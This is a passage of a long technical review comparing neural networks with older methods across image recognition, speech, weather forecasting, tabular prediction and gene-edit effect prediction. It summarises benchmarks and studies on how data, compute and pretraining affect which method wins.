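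Accuracy on ImageNet, measured here with a single guess, rose from 77.5% without the extra images to 79.2% with them, a modest gain for about 250 times as many images. For comparison, when the researchers trained the same kind of network on ImageNet alone, it scored 1.1 points higher than the version its inventors had released. The extra images helped more on a test of locating objects, where the score rose from 34.3 to 36.7.

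When Sun and colleagues pretrained on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, the object-detection score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so the gain per image fell steadily. More categories did not explain the rise. With 30 million images in each case, labels from 18,000 categories gave a score of 31.9 and labels from about 1,000 gave 31.2.

Sun and colleagues thought their results understated the value of data. They had chosen their settings from experience with a million images, and even four passes through the large collection took two months on 50 graphics processors. The study tested only convolutional networks, so it doesn't show how much data one kind of model needs to overtake another.

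### Data in place of built-in structure

A convolutional network has more built-in structure than a transformer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested whether data can replace that structure. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and processes them as a language model processes words. Attention connects every patch with every other from the first layer. Apart from the cutting, the network has almost no built-in information about which patches are neighbours.

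"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared vision transformers with convolutional networks after pretraining both on portions of Google's 300 million labelled images. With 9 million images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million or more it did better. The paper concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means built-in structure.

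The transformer also learned some of the missing structure. After training, the numbers that marked each patch's position were similar for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column. In the early layers, parts of the network used information mainly from nearby patches, much as a convolution does.

The next table compares the largest networks. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet images labeled correctly with one guess, and the last column gives the compute used for pretraining on Google's TPU chips.

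| Network | Pretraining images | Accuracy | Chip-core days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest vision transformer | 303 million | 88.55% | 2,500 |
| Large vision transformer | 303 million | 87.76% | 680 |
| Convolutional (Big Transfer) | 303 million | 87.54% | 9,900 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 85.30% | 230 |

When trained on the same 303 million images, the best transformer scored one percentage point higher than the convolutional network and used a quarter of the computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that other training choices also affect how much computation is needed. In a more controlled comparison, transformers needed between a quarter and half of the computation to reach the same performance.

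The crossing between 9 and 90 million images depended on how the researchers trained the networks. They used the same settings at every dataset size and, apart from stopping training early, took no extra steps to prevent overfitting on the smaller portions. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, kept the design of the basic vision transformer but adapted its training to scarce data. Much of the change was in data augmentation, which means training on altered versions of the same images.

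Dosovitskiy and colleagues' basic vision transformer reached about 78% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone, and about 84% after pretraining on a much larger labelled set. *MultiNet with Transformers* (2023), a paper on cancer diagnosis, reports that a retrained version, DeiT, reached 83.1% with no outside images. Better training therefore closed most of a gap that had seemed to require many millions of extra images. Training DeiT took less than three days on eight graphics processors.

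Training may have given transformers some of the assumptions about images that are built into convolutional networks. In augmentation, people alter the training images in ways they know leave an object's category the same, such as cropping them differently. Touvron and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate the answers of another network, called the teacher. A convolutional teacher helped more than a transformer teacher of similar accuracy, possibly because its answers carry some of its assumptions about images.

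Convolutional networks improved too. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices that researchers had mostly studied separately into a purely convolutional network that competed with the best transformers of the time. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the belief that convolutional networks fall behind on very large datasets. They pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. After further training on ImageNet, these networks matched the published results of vision transformers with similar computing budgets, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy.

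This comparison was between two kinds of neural network, so it is not direct evidence on whether networks beat other methods. It does test one reason for expecting them to, which is that a flexible method can learn from data what a more structured one has built in. The vision transformer's success supports that reason. But the results of Smith and colleagues suggest that removing structure gave no lasting advantage in accuracy, even with billions of images. A method with suitable built-in structure can do well on small datasets without falling behind on large ones.

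### Data, processors and method

On the Bing voice-search task, replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network raised the share of correct sentences from 63.8% to 69.6% with 24 hours of labelled speech. Doubling the speech to 48 hours then raised it to 71.7%. The improvement from changing the method was almost three times as large as the improvement from doubling the data, although a larger increase in data might have changed this result.

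Faster processors help explain why the change came when it did. Hinton and colleagues recall that speech researchers had used networks with one hidden layer two decades earlier, but the gains were too small to displace Gaussian mixtures. Neither the hardware nor the training algorithms of the time could handle many layers and large datasets. Graphics processors later made training 10 to 100 times faster, and the Toronto team trained its ImageNet network on two of them in about a week. Gaussian mixtures still had the practical advantage in 2012 that developers could easily spread their training across many ordinary machines. This made very large datasets easier to use, as it had with phrase counts.

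For later networks, the contributions of data and processors are harder to separate. Training one Deep Speech 2 network would have taken three to six weeks on a single graphics processor, so Amodei and colleagues used 8 or 16 and finished in three to five days. That speed let them try larger networks, and increasing the parameters from 18 million to 100 million lowered the error on ordinary recordings from 10.6% to 7.7% with the same training data. Larger networks can also gain more from a larger dataset. When Sun and colleagues switched from ImageNet to a set of 300 million images, the object-detection score rose by 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one.

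## Weather forecasting

Unlike the older methods in language, speech and images, the established method in weather forecasting did not learn from data but used physical equations that scientists had refined for decades. Neural networks trained on about four decades of past weather, a record that researchers cannot expand at will, overtook the best physics-based forecasts.

### How physics forecasts the weather

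Numerical weather prediction, the standard method, works in four steps:

- A program estimates the current state of the atmosphere. It takes a recent short-range forecast and corrects it with new observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and weather stations, about 60 million of them at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and its result an analysis.
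- A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how each cell will change over a short time.
- It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast.
- It runs the forecast again, typically 50 times, from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of this ensemble indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2022) points out that more computing power makes a physics-based weather model more accurate, but more historical data does not directly improve it. Experts have to improve its equations and approximations by hand. On a plot of error against training data, the physics model is therefore a horizontal line, and a neural network outperforms it once the network's error falls below that line.

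The networks are usually trained on ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by running one version of its physics model and data assimilation over decades of observations. It gives a complete hourly picture of the atmosphere on a grid with points about 28 km apart, including places that had no instruments.

### Learning from 39 years of weather

GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state consists of 227 numbers, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, for each of about a million grid points. The network then uses its own prediction as input to predict the next six hours, and repeats this step to forecast up to ten days ahead. Training adjusted its 37 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and ERA5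 reanalysis data from 1979 to 2017.

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's best single forecast, on weather from 2018. They counted each combination of variable, height and forecast time as a separate target, for a total of 1,380. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. Most of the targets where it did worse were in the stratosphere. Excluding the two highest levels, it did significantly better on 99.7% of targets. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, compared with about an hour for HRES.

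Part of GraphCast's advantage could have come from blurring. A network trained to minimise squared error smooths out details it can't predict reliably, whereas a physics model keeps them and scores worse when they are in the wrong place. Lam and colleagues therefore applied the best possible blurring to both forecasts, and GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of the targets.

A single forecast does not show how uncertain it is. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, starts from random noise and refines it into a possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead, so repeated runs produce an ensemble of forecasts. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reports that the model beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

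ECMWF then put its own neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily use on 25 February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% over physics models (ECMWF, 2025). An ensemble version followed in July. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics system for most variables. This is strong evidence because ECMWF built both systems and runs them side by side.

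The physics model is improving too. Haiden and Chevallier report that a November 2024 upgrade raised the physics ensemble's scores for the upper atmosphere more than any other single upgrade since 2011. That gain was several percent, which is smaller than the networks' lead.

### Hurricanes

Hurricanes are a harder test because they are rare and their strength depends on small-scale processes near the core. Forecasters used to rely on coarse global models for a storm's track and detailed local models for its intensity. *WeatherNext* (*Nature*, August 2026) describes a single network that predicts both. Google DeepMind trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and observations of nearly 5,000 past storms.

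For storms from 2023 and 2024, the network predicted track, intensity and the extent of the wind three days ahead about as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. It used a 28 km grid, much coarser than specialists had thought necessary for forecasting intensity. Google DeepMind says it is still not known why this works so well.

The 2026 hurricane season tested Google DeepMind's neural network on new storms. In *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared its forecasts through 6 September with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. The network predicted storm tracks better, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and intensity about equally well. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a blend of several models that corrects for their known biases.

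The official forecasts also draw on AI, however, so comparing the network with them may understate its lead over purely physics-based forecasts. Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, told AFP that it began using AI models in June 2025 and added Google DeepMind's to some of its blends in 2026 (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

Forecasters also need predictions that stay consistent. Brown said that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, which makes it difficult to plan an evacuation. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, the network had the smallest average track error, but its predicted track shifted much more than the official forecast. A former branch chief at the center thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

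AIFS forecast storm tracks well in 2025, but Lowry reports that its intensity forecasts were worse than assuming typical values for the storm's place and season. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by two-thirds in tests on 2025 storms. Google DeepMind's network did not have this problem, possibly because it had trained on observed storm intensities as well as reanalysis data.

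### Training data from the rival

The networks depend on the physics models they beat. According to ECMWF, most of the networks use ERA5 or ECMWF's daily analyses both as training data and as the starting point for each forecast. One could object that they have only learned to imitate a physics model while using less computation.

Imitating a physics model would not by itself make neural networks more accurate than that model. But ERA5 is a series of analyses, each corrected with observations. Suppose the physics model starts from the 6 a.m. analysis and puts a storm 50 km too far west at noon. The noon observations move the storm closer to its true position in the noon analysis, and the network trains on that corrected position. If the physics model makes the same mistake regularly, the network can learn to avoid it.

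The correction is weaker where observations are sparse, so the network can still learn the data's errors there. ERA5's rainfall data, for example, has known biases, so Lam and colleagues left rain out of their comparison.

Dependence on reconstructions of past weather also makes it harder to say what the true weather was. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted local heat records in 2022 in two of ECMWF's reconstructions. ERA5 contained about 623,000 and the analyses behind the daily forecasts about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. Each grid point and time of day counts separately, so one heatwave produces many records. A network tends to score better against the reconstruction it trained on.

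AIFS starts from the same analysis (an estimate of the current weather) as the physics model, so the comparison between them is fair but covers only the forecasting step. The networks have replaced the equations that move the weather forward, but they still rely on the older system to produce the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a system that forecasts directly from observations without an analysis, and reports that it can capture significant weather events. That is a much weaker result than beating the physics model across hundreds of targets.

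### Record-breaking weather

The laws of physics apply to a record heatwave as much as to an ordinary day, but a network learns from past weather, so it might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this on cases from 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their location and calendar month. The 2020 data had about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records.

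HRES had smaller errors on these records than GraphCast and two other networks at almost all forecast times, although the networks mostly did better over the whole year. The networks also forecast too few records, and the further the temperature rose above the old record, the more they underestimated it.

The way the networks were trained explains some of this. Suppose the record is 38°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34°C, if a cold front arrives, or 40°C, if it doesn't. The expected squared error is 9 for a forecast of 37°C and 18 for a forecast of either 34°C or 40°C. A network that minimises squared error will therefore forecast 37°C, which is below the record, even though a record is as likely as not. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast 40°C.

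The results also depend on which cases are scored. If researchers score only the days on which a record fell, false alarms don't count against a model, and one that always forecasts extremes looks good. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored the cases in which a model had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared the models again on several measures. HRES tended to win when only observed records counted, and the networks generally won on measures that covered all cases. The networks missed more records, while HRES gave more false alarms. One of the measures on which the networks won can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which favours models that forecast extremes less often.

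Ensembles avoid much of this problem because they give the probability of a record instead of a single temperature. Wessel and colleagues compared two neural ensembles, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (a later Google DeepMind model), with ECMWF's physics ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested the physics ensemble after a simple statistical correction based on its past errors. The first two rows of the table show the improvement over the uncorrected physics ensemble for forecasts three days ahead.

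| | Physics | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Probability of a heat record | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The correction, fitted to two years of past forecasts, removed more than half of WeatherNext 2's lead over the physics ensemble. As in machine translation, the size of a neural model's lead depends on how much care goes into the method it is compared with.

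These results score the forecasts against the analyses behind ECMWF's daily forecasts. When ERA5 was used instead, the results were mixed, and the physics ensemble gave better probabilities for heat records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's record forecasts by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. The evidence now favours the best neural ensembles for record heat, but it covers one variable in one year and does not settle whether networks can forecast unprecedented storms or rainfall.

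### A fixed record of the past

GraphCast beat HRES, a physics-based forecast, after training on 39 years of data, so that much data or less can be enough for a neural model to overtake it. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its networks beat HRES after little more than one pass through 38 years of hourly data.

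The training set had about 333,000 hourly snapshots of 74 million numbers each, or about 25 trillion numbers in total. It contained far less independent information than its size suggests, because the weather at one grid point is much like the weather 28 km away or an hour earlier. It also covered only 38 summers and 38 winters. A neural model can therefore outperform a strong competing method in a field where no one can collect more data on demand, provided that each example contains enough information.

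Weather forecasting error falls steeply with more training data. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five designs on ERA5 and fitted a power law without a floor to each one's error on six-hour forecasts. The exponents ranged from 0.34 for SFNO to 0.51 for Aurora, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data for SFNO and four times as much for Aurora. The slope depended on the design, whereas Hestness and colleagues had found that design barely affected it for language and speech. Because the slopes differed, the ranking changed with the amount of data. GraphCast had the lowest error after 30 terabytes of training data, but Aurora had a lower error than GraphCast after 100.

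The two studies disagree on how to use extra compute. Yu and colleagues favour more training data over larger models. Subramanian and colleagues, who used more compute, found that with ten times the compute, the best model is about 3.8 times as large and trains on about 2.7 times as many examples. That count includes repeated examples, because their larger runs went through the archive more than once. The scaling slopes may also depend on what the model forecasts. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* reports different patterns for wind and temperature, and *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) examines how the fit changes as forecasts extend further ahead.

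Better training has helped models learn more from the existing weather record. Subramanian and colleagues trained a 204-million-parameter network that matched GraphCast with, by their estimate, about a seventeenth of the training compute. But when they used their formula to plan two much larger runs, both ended with a higher loss than predicted. The most likely cause was overfitting, since the runs had gone through the archive about 6 and 14 times. Stronger measures against overfitting did not close the gap for the larger model.

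ECMWF is producing ERA6, a successor to ERA5 that will cover more than 75 years, and the first part is due towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). Researchers could also simulate weather that has never happened. KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, lists adding simulated extreme events to the training data as one possible remedy for the networks' trouble with record-breaking events. Those simulations would lack the observations that correct the physics model's errors in ERA5.

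## Tabular data

Neural networks took longest to outperform other methods on tables that mix numbers and categories. Each row is an example, such as a patient or a loan, and the task is to predict one column from the others. Neighbouring columns, such as age, postcode and blood pressure, need not be alike in the way that neighbouring pixels or points on a weather map tend to be. Many tables also have only a few thousand rows.

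### How boosted trees learn

According to *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026), gradient-boosted decision trees were the strongest predictors on tabular data for two decades. A decision tree splits rows into groups by their column values and makes the same prediction for every row in a group. Boosting builds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.

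This invented example predicts the rent of four flats from their size and location.

| Size | City centre? | Rent | First guess | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m² | no | 600 | 900 | 650 | 550 |
| 40 m² | yes | 700 | 900 | 650 | 750 |
| 80 m² | no | 1,000 | 900 | 1,150 | 1,050 |
| 80 m² | yes | 1,300 | 900 | 1,150 | 1,250 |

- The program starts with the average rent, 900. The errors are −300, −200, +100 and +400.
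- It tries each possible question and keeps the one whose answers explain most of the error. Here that is size. The average error is −250 for small flats and +250 for large ones, so the first tree adds those amounts.
- The errors are now −50, +50, −150 and +150. Size explains none of what is left, so the second tree asks about location and adds −100 or +100.

The sum of squared errors falls from 300,000 to 50,000 and then to 10,000. The remaining error comes from an interaction, because a central location adds 300 to the rent of a large flat but only 100 to that of a small one. A tree that splits on size and then on location can capture this. Programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost use trees with several splits, often build hundreds of them, and add only a fraction of each correction to limit overfitting.

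### Why networks fell behind

In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared four neural networks with four tree-based methods on 45 medium-sized tables. Each table had more than 3,000 rows, fewer than 500 columns and at least ten times as many rows as columns. As Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik (2024) recount in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Machine and Deep Learning Across Diverse Tabular Datasets*, XGBoost beat every network at predicting both numbers and categories, and tuning the networks did not reverse the result. Grinsztajn and colleagues gave three reasons:

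- Many tables contain uninformative columns. A tree never has to ask about a useless column, but a network starts with some weight on every column and has to learn to ignore the useless ones.
- The patterns are often irregular. A discount that starts at age 65 creates a jump, which a tree captures with one question. Networks tend to learn smoother functions.
- Each column has its own meaning. A tree asks about one column at a time. A network's first layer mixes all the columns into weighted sums, so it has no initial preference for "age" over an arbitrary blend of age and income.

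All three are cases of built-in structure that suits the problem, as convolution suits images.

A year later, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues tested 11 networks and 8 other methods on 176 classification tables. CatBoost and XGBoost did best on average and needed about a tenth of the computation. The researchers also looked for properties of a table that predicted the winner. Networks did relatively worse on tables that were irregular, had many rows, or had many rows per column. If more data favoured networks, they should have done relatively better on tables with many rows.

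Shmuel and colleagues' benchmark had 111 tables with between 43 and about 245,000 rows. The best tree-based method beat the best network on 74 tables and lost on 37. Networks won on 15 of the 36 tables with fewer than 1,000 rows (42%) and 22 of the 75 larger ones (29%). The paper concludes that small tables favour networks, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and the number of rows has almost no effect in the paper's own statistical model of which type of method wins (p = 0.97). Compared with tree-based methods, networks did better at classification than at predicting numbers, and better on tables whose columns had extreme values.

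The paper also reports predicting the winner with 86% accuracy, or on 31 of the 36 tables where the two sides differed significantly. Always guessing "trees" would have been right on 25. When all 20 methods were compared, AutoGluon, which combines networks with other methods, came first on 39 of the 111 tables, far more than any other. As with phrase counts in language modelling, adding the older method to the network still helped.

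### A weaker rival and a different answer

Larger datasets did favour networks over generalised additive models, a statistical method that gives each column its own smooth curve and adds the results:

prediction = g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gk(xk)

Users can plot each curve and see how a column affects the prediction. But the model can't represent interactions unless someone specifies them by hand. For the four flats, its best possible predictions are in the last column of the table, and each is off by 50.

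Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that tried both methods on a total of 430 datasets. Where a paper reported several versions of a method, they used the best. Neither method was consistently better on the three most common measures. Networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows and more columns, but this advantage narrowed over time. Many papers did not fully describe their networks, so it is hard to judge how well the researchers tuned them.

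The choice of comparison model may explain why more data helped networks here but not against trees. The error of an additive model without interactions, like that of logistic regression on raw inputs, stops falling at a level that a network can get below. Boosted trees also learn interactions, so they don't have this limit.

### Badly behaved learning curves

All these benchmarks compare methods at whatever size each table has. This is risky because error doesn't always fall steadily as rows are added. In *peaking*, the error falls, rises to a peak, and falls again. For one classical method, the peak is worst when the number of rows equals the number of columns. In *dipping*, the error rises and never recovers. In a *phase transition*, it drops suddenly after a long flat stretch. A network tested near a peak, or just before a sudden drop, can look worse than it would with slightly more data.

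Yan and colleagues' LCDB 1.1 database also covers newer methods for tabular data, and the risk varies widely among them. The researchers compared every pair of training sizes on each curve and counted only statistically significant violations.

| Method | Type | Badly behaved curves |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1.5% |
| TabPFN v2 | pretrained network | 1.5% |
| RealMLP | network with carefully chosen settings | 5.3% |
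| Basic network | network | 27.9% |
| TabNet | network designed for tables | 74.3% |

The figure for TabPFN v2 covers only the smaller tables, some of which the model's developers had used when designing it. TabNet also came last in Shmuel and colleagues' benchmark, with no wins. A benchmark that uses TabNet to represent neural networks is therefore weak evidence about RealMLP's performance, and even weaker evidence about TabPFN's.

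### Learning from invented tables

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023 and extended in *Nature* in 2025, does not train on the user's table at all. Its developers train it once, on millions of invented tables, in these steps:

- A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects. It computes each quantity from its causes with a random function and some noise, then picks some quantities as columns and one as the target.
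- The network reads the table with the target hidden in some rows and predicts the hidden values.
- Training adjusts the parameters to give the hidden values higher probability, and the process repeats with a new table.

The network takes the labelled rows of a real table together with the rows to predict, and it outputs the predictions in one pass without changing its parameters.

Neuralk-AI (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, explains why this can carry over to real data. The prediction that minimises the training loss is an average over every rule that could have produced the table:

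p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, rule) × p(rule | D)

Here D is the set of labelled rows, x is a new row and y is its target. Suppose half the invented tables follow one rule and half follow another. For a particular new row, the first rule gives a "yes" with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. If the labelled rows are three times as likely under the first rule, the rules get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the best prediction is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The network learns to approximate this calculation for a vast range of rules. How well it works on a real table depends on how closely the table resembles the invented ones.

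This also explains why TabPFN's early wins came on small tables, contrary to the usual claim that neural models win when there is more data. With 200 rows, many rules fit the data about equally well, so knowing which kinds of rule are common helps a great deal. A method that starts with less knowledge can catch up with 200,000 rows, because that much data rules out most of the wrong rules.

The first TabPFN accepted up to 1,000 rows, and the *Nature* version up to 10,000. The limit rose to 100,000 with version 2.5 and to a million with version 3, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), a report by the model's developer.

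### Who leads at which size

TabArena, a public leaderboard, compares methods on 51 tables that its maintainers selected from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). Most of the 51 have fewer than 100,000 rows. BeyondArena, from June 2026, has 142 tables, including some with a million rows. Both use Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

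The table gives ratings from October 2026 that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *TabAbax*. The developers of the benchmarks tuned the boosted trees for each dataset and averaged several versions. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Type | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM (Google) | pretrained network | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| TabAbax | pretrained network | 1,676 | 1,238 |
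| TabICLv2 | pretrained network | 1,561 | 1,170 |
| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

TabFM's lead over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons on TabArena but only 67% on BeyondArena. Part of the difference arises because a method that fails on a BeyondArena table receives the score of a default random forest, but the choice of tables clearly matters too.

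The leading model changes from month to month. On 16 November, Neuralk-AI found LimiX-2 first on TabArena and Nvidia's Kumo Tabular second, though the margins of error overlapped. LimiX-2 has 400 million parameters and comes from a Chinese company and a team at Tsinghua University, according to 凤凰网's *稳准智能联合清华发布Limix-2* (2026). Kumo Tabular leads on BeyondArena. Its developers used parts of both benchmarks to make design choices, which could inflate its scores on them, but it also came first on five other benchmarks.

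*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), which introduced BeyondArena, found that pretrained networks led on tables with up to 10,000 training rows and were competitive up to 100,000. On larger tables, tuned trees and ordinary networks, which train from scratch on each table, did better. Overall, pretrained networks were significantly ahead on half of the tables and level on another 20%.

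Pretrained networks also seemed to do badly on tables with many columns, with categories that take many values, and with test rows from a later period than the training rows, but these tables were often large too. When Purucker and colleagues analysed all the properties together, only two predicted a poor rank: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Several of the researchers also develop TabPFN or TabICL, so finding these weaknesses went against their interests. They tried only 25 settings for each conventional method, and more tuning might have widened those methods' lead.

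Newer networks have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Kumo Tabular ranks first overall on BeyondArena but ninth on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, behind TabPFN-3.5 and a mix of seven tuned networks and tree ensembles. It ranks fourth on unfamiliar groups.

*TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) reports similar results on 94 biomedical datasets. Pretrained networks were the strongest family, but boosted trees and tuned ordinary networks were highly competitive and often did best when time or computation was limited.

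### Pretraining or more data?

Both methods have the same labelled rows for each table in these benchmarks, so larger tables don't explain why the networks overtook boosted trees. Unlike the trees, the networks also use what they learned from other tables. Qu and colleagues trained the largest version of Kumo Tabular on about 138 million synthetic tables.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of the invented tables directly. They first kept TabICLv2's design and trained it on better invented tables, with more varied functions and more realistic categories. They then changed the design as well. The table shows the resulting TabArena ratings.

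| | Predicting numbers | Predicting categories |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 1,688 | 1,571 |
| Same design, better invented tables | 1,916 | 1,583 |
| New design as well | 2,024 | 1,647 |

For predicting numbers, two thirds of the gain came from the invented tables, with no additional real data. For predicting categories, most of the gain came from the design. The results in the first column are based on only 13 tables, but a gain of 228 points is large.

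A network can learn some of what boosted trees have built in by training on synthetic tables. The program that generates the tables for Kumo Tabular uses small tree ensembles as some of its random functions, which produces the abrupt jumps that are hard for networks to fit. It also discards a table if a small tree ensemble can't reliably predict the target better than the average does. Tree ensembles therefore help make the network's training data, as older methods do in weather forecasting.

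Neuralk-AI tested for two of the weaknesses that Grinsztajn and colleagues identified. Adding 500 columns of noise lowered the accuracy of its smallest network, Seldon-Mini, by only 0.5%. On a target that switches rapidly back and forth as one column increases, Seldon-Mini scored 90.6%, where the best possible score was 94.5%. TabICLv2 scored 50.0% on the same target, no better than guessing, so pretraining on synthetic tables alone doesn't remove the weakness.

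Pretraining on just any data is also not enough. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Czarnecki (2026) gave a leading language model whole tables as text and asked for predictions in one pass, without tools. When the number of columns in 31 datasets was varied, the language model was the only one of nine methods that became less accurate as columns were added.

The length of the invented tables used in pretraining affects how large a real table a network can handle. Qu and colleagues trained Kumo Tabular in three stages, on invented tables of 1,024 rows, then up to about 10,000, then up to 60,000. The largest version matched the finished network on real tables with up to about 1,000 training rows after the first stage, and up to about 10,000 after the second. The table size at which conventional methods catch up therefore depends partly on the pretraining, and longer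 invented tables might raise it further.

The computation needed to read a table is another obstacle, because it grows with the square of the number of rows. On tables with more than 200,000 rows, Kumo Tabular therefore averages 16 predictions, each made from a sample of 200,000 rows, whereas boosted trees can train on every row.

Pretrained networks lead on small tables and lose that lead on large ones. This is the reverse of claim (a), that a network wins above some dataset size, and it also counts against claim (b), that the lead grows with data. Ordinary networks better fit the usual claim that more data favors networks. Prior Labs reports that tuned ordinary networks have the highest ratings on BeyondArena's largest tables, ahead of boosted trees. But only 22 of the tables have more than 100,000 training rows, and the ratings at different sizes come from different tables, so they don't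 show the size at which ordinary networks overtake boosted trees.

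## Predicting the effects of gene edits

Pretraining made neural networks the strongest method on small tabular datasets. It has achieved much less so far in cell biology, even though researchers there pretrain networks on measurements from millions of cells and the competing methods are often just averages and sums.

### From one edit to thousands of genes

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA shows how active the gene is. Tools based on CRISPR can lower or raise a chosen gene's activity, which changes the activity of other genes. We call this "editing" the chosen gene, although the experiments described here don't alter the DNA itself. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers edit different genes in different cells and then count the RNA from every gene in each cell.

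The task is to predict the average activity of thousands of genes after an edit that is missing from the training data. No laboratory can measure every combination of edits, because humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, and the response also depends on cell type.

Single-cell foundation models borrow the idea behind language models, typically learning to predict some of a cell's gene activity from the rest. Researchers hope that a model that has learned how genes relate in millions of unedited cells can predict the effect of changing one gene. In *The Landscape of Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Ding (2026) describes the broader aim as replacing separate tools for each task with one general predictive model, but lists predicting the effects of edits among the remaining challenges.

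### A test against simple arithmetic

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these pretrained models: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. It also tested two other networks, CPA and GEARS (which uses a database of gene functions).

The first test used cells from a leukaemia cell line, K562, in which an earlier team had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single edits and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits and compared the models with two rivals:

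- The "no change" baseline predicts the activity measured in unedited cells.
- The additive baseline adds the two single effects: prediction = A + B − control.

If a gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 5.0 in unedited cells, 6.0 after edit A and 5.5 after edit B, the additive prediction for both edits together is 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5. This baseline requires no training and uses no data on pairs of edits. All seven networks had substantially larger errors.

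The additive baseline can't predict interactions, where a pair of edits has more or less effect than the sum of their single effects. A flexible model should be good at finding these. About 4% of the measurements showed an interaction, but none of the networks found them better than the "no change" baseline. That baseline can find some because its prediction differs from the sum wherever the single effects are large, so it correctly flags pairs whose combined effect is unexpectedly small. The networks also mostly predicted weaker effects than the sum, and their rare predictions of stronger ones were seldom right.

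The second test asked for the effect of editing a gene that no training example had edited. One rival was simply the average over all training edits. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

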